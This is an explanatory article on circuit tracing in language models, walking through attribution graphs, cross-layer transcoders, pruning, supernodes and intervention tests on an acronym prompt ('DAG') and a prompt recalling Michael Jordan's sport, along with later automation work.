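# Circuit tracing on two simple prompts: completing an acronym and recalling Michael Jordan's sport

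## How a prompt becomes an attribution graph

Circuit tracing is a method for finding which internal steps lead a language model to output a particular word. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behavior in terms of its internal parts. Training produces these parts by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the network predicts text well, and the resulting numbers have no labels.

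A team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the method in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 27 March 2025). The paper explains the method mostly using "18L", an 18-layer research model trained only to predict the next token of text. A companion paper applies the method to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The explanation mostly uses two prompts, along with a third example on adding 36 and 59. In the first, 18L receives "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The group is fictional, so 18L cannot have memorised its acronym. In the second, 18L receives "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and continues with "basketball", which it almost certainly recalls from memory.

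In the Latent Space podcast episode *The Utility of Interpretability*, Ameisen likened earlier work to a brain scan. Researchers could list the concepts that were active while a model answered, a "bag of features", but could not see how one concept led to another. The new work shows those connections. In another podcast interview, O'Reilly's *Emmanuel Ameisen on LLM Interpretability*, Ameisen compared the new work to a debugger, which shows a programmer the value of every variable while a program runs.

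Outside researchers can now run the method with an open-source library released by Anthropic. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built the library, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues have since replicated and extended the work with researchers from Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

### Tokens, layers and logits

A language model handles text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. 18L's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has a special token that works like a caps-lock key. 18L therefore produced the lowercase token "dag", which Ameisen and colleagues write as "DAG" for ease of reading.

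The model first turns each token into an embedding, a vector made up of a long list of numbers. This embedding starts the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. By the top layer, the stream at the last position holds the last token's embedding plus everything the layers have added there.

A layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between token positions. A head's QK part sets how much weight the head gives to each earlier position, and its OV part sets what the head copies from there. The weights a head gives to the positions in one prompt make up its attention pattern. The MLP works on each position separately. It feeds the vector through many simple units, called neurons, and adds the result to the stream. In 18L, the first layer has no MLP, but the other 17 do.

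After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. Explaining why 18L answered "basketball" therefore means finding what raised the logit of "basketball" at the final token, "of".

### Features in place of neurons

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so neurons are less natural units of study than they seem. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Ameisen illustrated this for Latent Space with a model that has two neurons and five concepts. The two neurons define a plane, and the five concepts are directions in it, arranged like the spokes of a wheel. Neighbouring directions overlap a little because five have to fit in two dimensions.

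Superposition makes circuits hard to trace. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an interpretable concept typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity to account for. Their remedy is a transcoder, which replaces one MLP and is trained to give the same output from the same input. It uses a much larger set of units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time.

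A feature starts out as a row of numbers, and people find its meaning by looking at the text on which it is active. Ameisen told O'Reilly to imagine searching a person's brain for basketball. One would show the person basketball videos and watch which region lights up. Next would come football videos, which should activate the same sports region but otherwise produce different activity, and then a video of an apple.

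Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. In symbols, let x be the residual stream at layer ℓ. The feature activations there are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ)),

where W_enc is a learned encoder matrix and JumpReLU is a function that returns zero until its input passes a threshold and returns the input unchanged after that. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what all features at that layer and below write to it:

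ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) · a(ℓ′), summed over all ℓ′ ≤ ℓ.

W_dec is a decoder matrix, and each pair of layers has its own. Training lowers the squared difference between ŷ and the true MLP output, and a second penalty keeps most activations at zero.

The cross-layer design shortens the graphs. In many models the residual stream grows larger from layer to layer, so information must be amplified repeatedly to stay readable. A transcoder that serves a single layer needs a new feature for each round of amplification. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", such per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT collapsed them all into features at layer 1. For a capital-city analogy of this kind, the average path from prompt to output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original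 model does use a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark representations that reinforce one another, the CLT graph hides it.

The team trained CLTs of several sizes for 18L. The largest has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active on an average token, and its reconstruction error is about 11.5%. When this CLT replaced all the MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that 18L predicts correctly with less than 80% confidence. Agreement would presumably be higher on the easier continuations this excluded.

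CLTs fit bigger models less closely. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and an error of 21.7%. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, and their best usable version left 27% of the variance unexplained. The fit was by far the worst in the middle layers. With an equal budget of features at every layer, the unexplained share passed 40% in layers 15 to 19. The models and training methods differ too much for a strict ranking, but 18L is clearly a favourable case.

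Recent work has also strengthened the case for using neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In late layers, close to half of the active features matched a single neuron in both what they read and what they wrote. A stand-in that used only the most active neurons, with one learned linear correction, also came closer to the original model's output probabilities than transcoders did. Transcoders did clearly better on narrow concepts. The best-matching transcoder feature fired on 75.6% of the two-word phrases tested, whereas the best-matching neurons almost never did.

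Ameisen and colleagues had compared their CLT with thresholded neurons in 18L, without any such correction, and found the CLT better on every measure. They also say that graphs of raw neurons should give useful insights. Features are therefore one possible choice of unit, and some of them may be equivalent to individual neurons.

### The local replacement model

A stand-in that changes the top token on half of the hard prompts is too loose to explain any one of them. Errors at one layer also feed into the next and compound. The team therefore builds a corrected version for each prompt, the local replacement model:

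1. Run 18L on the prompt and record every attention pattern, every MLP output and every normalisation denominator. (The model rescales the residual stream before its parts read it, and the denominator is the number it divides by.)
2. Put the CLT features in place of the MLPs.
3. Hold the attention patterns and the denominators at their recorded values.
4. At each layer and token position, add back the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction, as a fixed vector.

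The result exactly reproduces every activation and logit of 18L on that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that both models use the same mechanism to reach the answer. Ameisen and colleagues compare the result to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point but becomes less accurate farther away. They therefore check their graphs by intervening on 18L itself.

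Step 3 makes the effects of features on one another linear. In the ordinary model, an attention head's output is the product of the weights it gives to earlier positions and the content it copies from them, and both depend on the residual stream. Doubling an upstream feature changes the content and may also change the weights, so no single number describes the feature's effect. Freezing the pattern makes the weights constant. Suppose a head at the last position puts a weight of 0.7 on "Digital". The frozen model multiplies whatever the features at "Digital" wrote by 0.7 and by the head's fixed OV matrix, so doubling what they wrote doubles what arrives. Freezing the denominators likewise turns division by a varying quantity into division by a constant. With the MLPs also gone, the only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold inside each feature.

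Freezing has a cost, because the graph then records what the heads moved and leaves out why they attended where they did.

### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the errors from step 4, and the logits of candidate outputs. An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

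where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. To get w, one follows every linear route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, whether it runs straight up the residual stream or through the OV parts of attention heads, and adds the routes together.

Everything between two features is linear, so a feature's incoming edges sum exactly to its input, which JumpReLU then compares with the threshold. Suppose a feature has four incoming edges. One source feature has activation 5 and connection strength 0.6, so it contributes 3. Another has activation 2 and strength 0.5, so it contributes 1. A token embedding contributes −0.5 and an error node contributes 0.25, which brings the input to 3.75. If the threshold is 1, the feature is active at 3.75. The edges account for the whole input because this kind of CLT has no bias terms, as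 Zhuo and colleagues note.

Error nodes take part in the sum like any other source, but they have no incoming edges and no interpretation, so tracing stops at them. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware spelled with scrambled capitals and stray letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace where the refusal came from.

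In practice, the program picks a target node and runs one backward pass from it through the frozen model. It then multiplies the signal that reaches each earlier node by that node's output, which gives all the edges into the target at once. Because each target needs its own pass, the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. For long prompts, the program can start at the logits and compute edges only into the nodes that have been most influential so far. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applies the same procedure to other models, stops at the 7,500 most influential features.

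### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes that most affect the output, including those that affect it only through other nodes.

The algorithm first replaces every edge weight with its absolute value, so that a feature which pushes hard against the answer ranks as high as one that pushes for it. It then scales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting table A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. An entry of A gives the share of the target's input that comes directly from the source. The entries of A² cover paths of two steps, those of A³ paths of three, and so on. Adding them all gives the total influence of each node on each other node:

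B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. Edges only run forward through the network, so the series ends by itself. The row of B that belongs to the output logit holds every node's score. If the graph has several candidate outputs, the algorithm averages their rows and weights each by its probability.

A small invented graph for the acronym, with token embeddings left out, shows the arithmetic. The logit for "DAG" receives 6 from a "say DAG" feature (which raises the score of that token), 3 from a feature for the word "Group" and 1 from a stray feature. The "say DAG" feature receives 4 from "Group", 2 from "Digital" and 2 from "Analytics". Dividing each input by its node's total gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the logit, and 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for "say DAG".

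| Node | Direct share | Share through "say DAG" | Score | Running share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "say DAG" | 0.6 | – | 0.6 | 37.5% |
| "Group" | 0.3 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.6 | 75% |
| "Digital" | – | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.15 | 84.4% |
| "Analytics" | – | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.15 | 93.8% |
| stray feature | 0.1 | – | 0.1 | 100% |

"Digital" and "Analytics" rank above the stray feature although neither connects directly to the logit. The algorithm keeps nodes in rank order as long as their cumulative share stays within the threshold. A threshold of 0.95 drops only the stray feature, while 0.8 also drops "Digital" and "Analytics", two of the three words needed for the acronym. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes a slightly different rule, which keeps the smallest set of nodes that reaches the threshold. That rule would keep one more node here, which hardly matters in a graph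 of hundreds.

By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence on the output. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence. They keep the edges that carry about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They picked both thresholds by hand and call the choice arbitrary.

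A completeness score measures the effect of pruning. It is the average share of each node's input that comes from non-error nodes, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) gives much the same definition for Neuronpedia, a public website for such graphs. Nodes removed by pruning also count as errors. In the invented example, pruning at a threshold of 0.8 leaves only half of the input to "say DAG" accounted for.

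The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score because it counts only influence that runs from the prompt's tokens to the output, and excludes influence that starts in an error. On one sample prompt, the 10-million-feature CLT scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Per-layer transcoders with the same number of features scored 0.78 for completeness but only 0.37 for replacement.

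Ameisen and colleagues show the effect of the threshold on another acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which 18L completes with "SG":

| Threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the pruning threshold from 0.95 to 0.8 removes 181 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.17. Lowering it further to 0.7 removes only 28 more nodes but reduces completeness by another 0.12. The default is near the point where further pruning loses much more completeness per node removed. Even at the default, about 30% of the weighted input to the remaining nodes comes from errors or pruned nodes.

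A person can go through 55 nodes one by one, but many pruned graphs have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The team makes these larger graphs readable by manually grouping features with the same role into supernodes.

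## What the two graphs show

Ameisen and colleagues present each example as a simplified diagram of boxes and arrows, alongside the full interactive graph. A box is a supernode or a token, and an arrow represents the direct effect of one box on another or on the output logit. The team chose the contents of the boxes by hand, so the diagrams depend partly on their judgement.

### Supernodes

On the acronym prompt, three features are active at "Digital". They respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The team treats them as one unit because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and because all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes.

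Ameisen and colleagues group features into a supernode if they are active in similar contexts, raise and lower similar tokens, or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They generally want the members to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. Otherwise, if one feature raised a logit by 3 and another lowered it by 3, the diagram would show no effect even though both features have strong effects.

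One reason for grouping is that CLT features are often narrower than the concepts people care about. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve, only features that covered some of them. Features from larger CLTs appeared to be even less general. A supernode groups such partial features, but a different prompt may activate a different subset of them, which makes it hard to follow one mechanism across prompts.

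The strength of an arrow between two supernodes is a weighted average of the summed edges from the source group to each feature in the target group. Features that get a larger share of their input from outside their own group get more weight. In an invented example, the target group has two features. The first gets 80% of its input from outside the group, and its edges from the source group add up to 0.4. The second gets only 20% from outside, and its edges add up to 0.1. The arrow's strength is (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.34, whereas a plain average would give 0.25. The second feature gets less weight because it mostly relays activity from its own group, so it reveals little about where that activity came from.

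Ameisen and colleagues also tried to form the groups automatically, for example by clustering features with similar decoder vectors or similar positions in the graph. No automated method they tried covered the range of groupings they needed.

### Labels

Naming the boxes also takes judgement. Input features, common in early layers, are active on particular tokens or closely related ones, so the team could usually label them from the texts that activate them. Output features, common in late layers, raise the scores of particular tokens, and the team calls them "say X" features. Features in the middle layers are more abstract. To label them, the team looked at the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote or suppress, and the features they connect to. The team sometimes started from labels written by a language model but generally found human labels more reliable.

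Human labels can be wrong too. In their addition example, Ameisen and colleagues could check each feature against every sum of two numbers below 100, and they found numerous mistakes in labels they had based on text examples alone. For instance, they had labeled one feature as representing sums ending in 5 in general, when it represented only the addition of a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9. Features for acronyms and sports facts can't be checked exhaustively in this way, so similar mistakes there would be harder to notice.

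### The acronym graph

The prompt already ends in "(N", so 18L has only three letters left to add. Because "DAG" is a single token, 18L outputs all three at once. It must therefore work out both the letters and their order internally before it outputs the token.

Three main paths lead to "DAG", one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group":

1. At each word, a group of features responds to that word.
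2. Attention heads carry information from the word to the last position of the prompt. There, MLPs amplify it, which activates features for the word's first letter in its correct place. "Digital" promotes "say D_", "Analytics" promotes "say _A", and "Group" promotes features for a final G.
3. The letter features raise "say DAG" and the logit. "Analytics" acts largely through "say _A" and then "say DA_", a group for tokens that begin with DA. "Digital" also feeds into "say DA_".
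4. "say DAG" raises the logit of "DAG".

An invented example shows how these features can single out one answer. Suppose the candidate tokens are "DAG", "DAB", "DOG" and "TAG", and each letter in the right place adds 1 to a token's logit. "DAG" gets 3 and the others get 2. If "say DA_" then adds 1 to "DAG" and "DAB", and "say DAG" adds 1 to "DAG" alone, the totals are 5, 3, 2 and 2. The letter features alone put "DAG" first, and the later features widen its lead from 1 to 2.

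"say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" are all in layer 13 or later, so this part of the assembly happens near the end of the 18-layer model. The "say D_" box contains six features and the "say _A" box only one, so an arrow may represent the combined effect of several features or the effect of just one.

Each group also has a direct edge to the logit. These edges represent routes that pass through attention heads but through no other MLP. "Digital" therefore raises the "DAG" logit both through the letter features and through its direct edge.

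Two further groups have positive edges to the logit. One responds to being inside an acronym and the other to an N at the start of an acronym. They may help explain why 18L continues with an acronym and why it leaves out the N, which the letter paths do not explain. "National" has very little influence in the graph, probably because it mainly affects attention patterns.

The main paths all begin at words in the prompt. This is expected, because the name is made up and 18L has to build its acronym from the initials.

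### The basketball graph

In the second example, the answer does not appear in the prompt. 18L gives "basketball" a probability of 65%, and the graph has two main paths to that answer.

One path starts from the words "plays" and "sport". It promotes features for sport in general and a "say a sport" group, which raises the logits of "basketball", "football" and other sports. The other path starts from a group of features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities. It promotes features related to basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football".

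Neither path has to determine the answer on its own, because their effects on the logits add together. To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so adding a fixed amount to a token's logit multiplies its odds by a fixed factor. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the vocabulary consists of "basketball", "football" and 100 unrelated words, all starting with a logit of 0. The sport path adds 3 to both sports. The Jordan path adds 2 to "basketball" and subtracts 1 from "football".

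| Active paths | "basketball" | "football" | All unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0% | 1.0% | 98.0% |
| Sport only | 14.3% | 14.3% | 71.3% |
| Jordan only | 6.9% | 0.3% | 92.8% |
| Both | 58.0% | 2.9% | 39.1% |

The sport path makes each sport about 20 times as likely relative to any unrelated word, but leaves the two sports equally likely. The Jordan path separates them. "Basketball" becomes more likely than all the unrelated words combined only with both paths. In 18L, the sport path may not raise every sport equally, and the vocabulary is far larger than in this example.

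In the acronym graph, the paths from "Digital" and "Analytics" join at "say DA_", before the output, whereas the main paths in the basketball graph stay largely separate until the logit. Some groups in the basketball graph, including "Michael Jordan" and a group for phrases like "sport of" and "game of", also have direct edges to the logit through attention heads alone, as some do in the acronym graph.

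The step from Jordan to basketball is where the recalled fact enters the graph, since nothing else in the prompt points to that sport. How 18L recognises Jordan in the first place is less clear. Ameisen and colleagues describe a complex set of mechanisms at the token "Jordan", and they put a mixed collection of features into one supernode:

- features sensitive to "Michael"
- a layer 1 feature that already responds to the pair "Michael Jordan"
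- features for other celebrities
- features that respond to Michael Jordan and to unrelated concepts as well.

Layer 1 is the earliest layer where a CLT feature could identify the full name, because layer 0 has no MLP. The last kind includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". The team keeps such features if they share some aspect that matters for the prompt. This is reasonable for a graph of one prompt, because the feature is active there and its edges show what it contributes. But the label describes only what these features do on this prompt, so the box is not a single, clean representation of Michael Jordan.

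### Grouping features automatically

Annotating one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. Several teams have since tried to automate the work, mostly testing their methods on the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". To answer "Austin", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) measures how each feature responds to a handful of related prompts. One feature in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, was active at "is" in the Dallas prompt and looked like a detector for that word. On the other prompts it was also active at "the" and "as", each time just before the word "capital", so fixed rules labelled it "Say (capital)". The same approach might help separate output features from input features in the acronym graph, although Birardi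 and Paulo tested it only on two-step factual questions.

For the Dallas prompt, the program put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. The resulting graph had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human annotation of the same prompt, with 21 features in five supernodes, scored 0.70 and 0.30. Omitted features count as errors, so the program had a considerable advantage because it selected more than 20 times as many features. The comparison therefore does not establish that the program's groups are better.

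Birardi and Paulo therefore also tested the groups by suppressing the features for one state and amplifying those for another, to see whether Gemma would name the second state's capital. With Texas as the target, the program's groups succeeded for 40 of 49 starting states and the human groups for 38, while random features never succeeded. The human annotation supplied only the Texas features, because nobody had annotated the other 49 graphs.

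Over all pairs of states, the program's groups succeeded 72.8% of the time. The rate was 77.8% for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters. These are best-case rates, since Birardi and Paulo tried several combinations of groups and adjusted the strength for each pair. Random features had similar advantages but did not exceed 7.6% in any of the four areas.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups individual neurons instead of trained features. For each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, the method calculates how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributed to each candidate output. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and a language model describes each group. The researchers still choose the number of groups by hand.

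A second language model uses each description to predict the group's inputs or outputs, and the description's score is the correlation between prediction and measurement. On eight groups that people had already selected for the Dallas prompt, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.774 for inputs, against 0.779 for an expert's descriptions, and 0.812 for outputs, against the expert's 0.648. The automatic descriptions had some advantage because only the best-scoring of 20 attempts counted.

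When the program also formed the groups, one was labeled "Dallas Texas". Switching this group off cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. This is good evidence that the group matters for identifying the state.

The simplest method comes closest to the two examples here. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to describe each feature from text examples and then sort the descriptions into supernodes. The paper compared the results with 15 human-annotated graphs for Gemma-2-2B, including one for the Michael Jordan prompt. Both the human and the automatic version of that graph contain an explicit basketball group between the prompt and the answer, which suggests that the intermediate step is not specific to 18L. The agreement is not fully independent, though, because GPT-5 mini was given the prompt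 and Gemma's three most likely next tokens when it sorted the features.

The 15 graphs also include one for an acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IAS", which Gemma completes with "G". Only one letter is missing, so this prompt does not test how a model combines several letters into one token.

Patel and colleagues tested how well a language model could match features to the description of their group. When choosing among ten features, the model picked the right one 66.6% of the time for groups made by people and 80.8% of the time for automatically made groups of similar size. The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions about capitals.

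The method did much worse on addition. A language model judged that only 12 of 1,885 group names described a step in the arithmetic, with most of the others naming digits or numbers in general. Yet in a sample of these graphs, the language model picked the right feature 87% of the time. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals the mechanism. Their method ignores each feature's layer and position and the edges between features. That would be a serious problem for the acronym graph, where the order of the letters matters.

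In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) argue that decoder vectors from different layers are not directly comparable, which may help explain why clustering by decoder vectors did not work well enough for Ameisen and colleagues. They instead compare the contexts in which features are most active, and they report groups similar to those people made for the Dallas prompt. Automatic grouping is now practical for simple factual questions, but it remains unproven on acronyms like "DAG".

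### What the diagrams leave out

Ameisen and colleagues did not score the coherence of their supernodes and left readers to judge it. Readers can do this by opening each feature in the interactive graphs and looking at the texts that activate it.

It is harder to judge how much of the model's behavior the diagrams explain. The team chose not to measure this because the simplified diagrams often leave out parts that are necessary but "boring". A diagram for an addition problem, for example, may omit features that only indicate that the text is a math problem. The completeness scores for pruned graphs do not apply to the diagrams, which contain fewer features.

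The human annotation of the Dallas prompt gives a rough idea of how large the gap can be. Its replacement score of 0.30 means that about 70% of the influence from the prompt to the answer involved omitted features or reconstruction errors. That graph describes a different model and prompt, so the figure for either 18L diagram could be considerably higher or lower.

Adding the omitted features back would not remove the error nodes. The labels also lose information. Ameisen and colleagues write that their interpretations are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when and how strongly a feature is active.

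## Testing the graphs by changing the model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which may reach "DAG" or "basketball" through different mechanisms than 18L does. Researchers cannot distinguish two mechanisms by comparing outputs if the outputs are always the same. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) likens the replacement model to a model organism in biology, which researchers study in place of the organism they want to understand.

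*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, gives a simple case where the CLT's mechanism differs from the network's. Its LessWrong version describes a toy network with two layers and four inputs, a, b, c and d. The first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d. The second layer checks whether both are true. The researchers set the weights by hand, so they knew the mechanism, and then trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. The CLT reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but its second-layer features were never active. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table that mapped the inputs directly to the answer. A graph built from this CLT would therefore show one step, although the network uses two.

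Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by intervening on 18L itself. If "Digital" promotes "say D_", suppressing "Digital" in 18L should weaken "say D_" and lower the logit of "DAG".

### Constrained patching

18L contains no CLT features, so the team cannot simply switch one off. They instead change the MLP outputs by the amount that the feature contributes to them in the CLT. They call their procedure constrained patching:

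1. Run 18L on the prompt and record every MLP output and attention pattern.
2. Choose the features to change, their new activations and a range of layers.
3. Run 18L again. At each layer in the range, replace the MLP output with the recorded one plus the change in what the chosen features write there.
4. After the last layer in the range, let the MLPs compute their outputs as usual. Keep the attention patterns at their recorded values throughout.
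5. Compare the later features and the output with those of the first run.

The procedure needs a range of layers because a CLT feature can write to many layers. An edge in the graph sums all the writes that reach its target, so a change at a single layer would test only part of the edge.

Adding the change at every layer while the model runs normally would have the opposite problem, because it would count some effects twice. Suppose a feature writes 1 unit to layer 2 and 1 unit to layer 3, for a full effect of 2 units, and that in 18L the MLP at layer 3 produces its unit because it reads the unit from layer 2. If the team adds 1 unit at layer 2, the MLP at layer 3 outputs 1 more unit. Adding the feature's write to layer 3 as well brings the total to 3 units. Over many layers, this error could become large. Constrained patching holds the output of layer 3 at the recorded value plus 1, which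 gives the correct total of 2.

The drawback is that the MLPs inside the range cannot respond to the change. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, the change may alter the input to a feature at layer 3, but the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5 are already fixed, so any further effects are at least partly lost until layer 6.

The team also describes an alternative called iterative patching, which recomputes the features inside the range and so captures these consequences. However, it repeatedly converts activations into features and back, so errors can build up. It also changes more things at once, which makes it a less precise test of a particular edge.

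### Steering factors

The steering factor M is the number by which the team multiplies a feature's activation. If the original activation is a, the new one is M × a, and the change is (M − 1) × a. For a feature with an activation of 4:

| Steering factor | New activation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | +4 |
| 0 (removal) | 0 | −4 |
| −1 (reversal) | −4 | −8 |
| −5 | −20 | −24 |

Reversing a feature therefore changes the MLP outputs twice as much as removing it. It also puts 18L in an unusual state, since a CLT feature's activation is never negative on real text. Reversing a "Digital" feature removes the word's influence and also pushes against whatever the word normally promotes. A large effect at −1 can therefore overstate how much the feature contributed to the original answer.

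Ameisen and colleagues use negative factors because setting features to 0 often did not change the output much. They call their choice of factors "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, even when the features play the expected roles. For example, the limited range of layers makes it hard to measure a feature's entire effect.

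### Reversing the words in the acronym

18L normally gives "DAG" a probability of 99%. A figure in *Circuit Tracing* shows that reversing the "Group" supernode lowered "DAG" to 1% and raised "ADA" to 85%. The next most likely answers were "DAM" at 4%, "DAN" at 3% and "DA" at 2%. All four answers contain "DA", so "Digital" and "Analytics" seem to have still contributed to the output, while the final G was lost.

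"ADA" is still a surprising winner, because D is its second letter. One possible explanation is that a feature in the "say DA_" group promotes "ada" more than any other token, while "dag" comes tenth. The label "say DA_" is therefore a simplification, and someone relying on it alone would probably not have predicted "ADA".

The team also reversed other supernodes one at a time and measured the total activation of each remaining supernode as a fraction of its original value. Reversing a word's supernode suppressed the features for that word's letter in the acronym. The activation of "say DA_" fell when the team reversed either "Digital" or "Analytics". This fits the graph, in which both words feed into "say DA_".

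Reversing the letter features affected the output less consistently. At −1, "say _A" and "say DA_" each had only a minor effect on the logit, though "say _A" did have an effect at −5. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the weak result at −1 partly to the group having only one feature and affecting the logit indirectly.

The same steering factor can therefore change total activation by very different amounts. If every feature had an activation of 4, reversing the six features in "say D_" would change their total activation by 48, while reversing the one feature in "say _A" would change its activation by 8. Even a factor of −5 would change the "say _A" feature by only 24. So the weak result at −1 is not strong evidence against the path through "say _A". The result at −5 is not strong evidence for the path either, because a large enough change to almost any feature might affect the output.

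### Finding the layers that matter

The graph also predicts the layers at which an intervention should work best. "Analytics" acts on the "DAG" logit mostly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", which are all in layer 13 or later. To test this, the team steered each "Analytics" feature strongly in the negative direction (10×) over a range of layers that always started at layer 1, and varied the layer where the range ended.

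They expected the effect to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the range extended towards the final layer, because constrained patching fixes the MLP outputs inside the range. Suppose steering "Analytics" lowers the logit by 1 through attention heads alone and by another 4 through the letter features. If the range ends at layer 10, the later MLPs can still respond, so the logit falls by 5. If it ends at layer 17, the MLP outputs that carry the letter features are fixed, so the logit falls by only 1. If it ends between those layers, only some of the letter features can respond.

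The interventions were indeed most effective when they ended before the layers with the acronym features. This is good evidence that the late MLPs of 18L itself, not only those of the stand-in, pass on much of the effect of "Analytics". It does not prove that "say _A" and the other named features are responsible, because extending the range to another layer fixes that layer's entire MLP output.

### Suppressing the sport and the athlete

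Ameisen and colleagues again used a factor of −1 on the basketball prompt. Suppressing either "sport" or "Michael Jordan" had a large effect on the "basketball" logit but a comparatively small effect on the other supernode. They take this to confirm that the two paths run in parallel. If the Jordan features worked mainly by activating the sport features, suppressing them should have weakened the sport features considerably.

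Only one direction of this test is informative, though, because 18L processes text from left to right, so features at the token "sport" cannot affect features at the earlier token "Jordan". The evidence for parallel paths is that suppressing "Michael Jordan" did not substantially weaken "sport".

Suppressing "basketball discussion", the group between Jordan and the answer, also had a large effect on the logit, which supports the claim that the Jordan path runs through features about basketball. However, the paths are partly connected. In the interactive graph, one of these basketball features gets input from many Jordan features and a smaller amount from features for "sport" and "play", so suppressing "sport" should weaken the basketball group a little.

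### How demanding the tests are

Some of these results were almost certain in advance. The team calculated the direct edges with attention frozen, and the intervention freezes it in the same way, so changing the first feature of a pair must affect the second much as the edge predicts. Ameisen and colleagues say that such edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and that confirmation is guaranteed if the intervention's layer range ends at the layer where the second feature reads its input. They therefore regard the later, knock-on effects as the real test.

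One chain runs from "Analytics" to "say _A", "say DA_", "say DAG" and finally the logit. When the team reverses "Analytics", the fall in "say _A" is almost guaranteed. "Analytics" also has direct edges to "say DA_", so much of the fall there could have been guaranteed too, rather than being a knock-on effect of the fall in "say _A". For one "say DA_" feature, the interactive graph in *Circuit Tracing* lists direct edges of 0.083, 0.065, 0.056 and 0.047 from four "Analytics" features, and an edge of only 0.038 from a "say _A" feature.

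The logit also has a direct edge from "Analytics", so a fall in the logit alone does not establish the chain. The layer sweep is more informative because it compares what happens when the late MLPs can respond and when they cannot, and the difference comes from knock-on effects.

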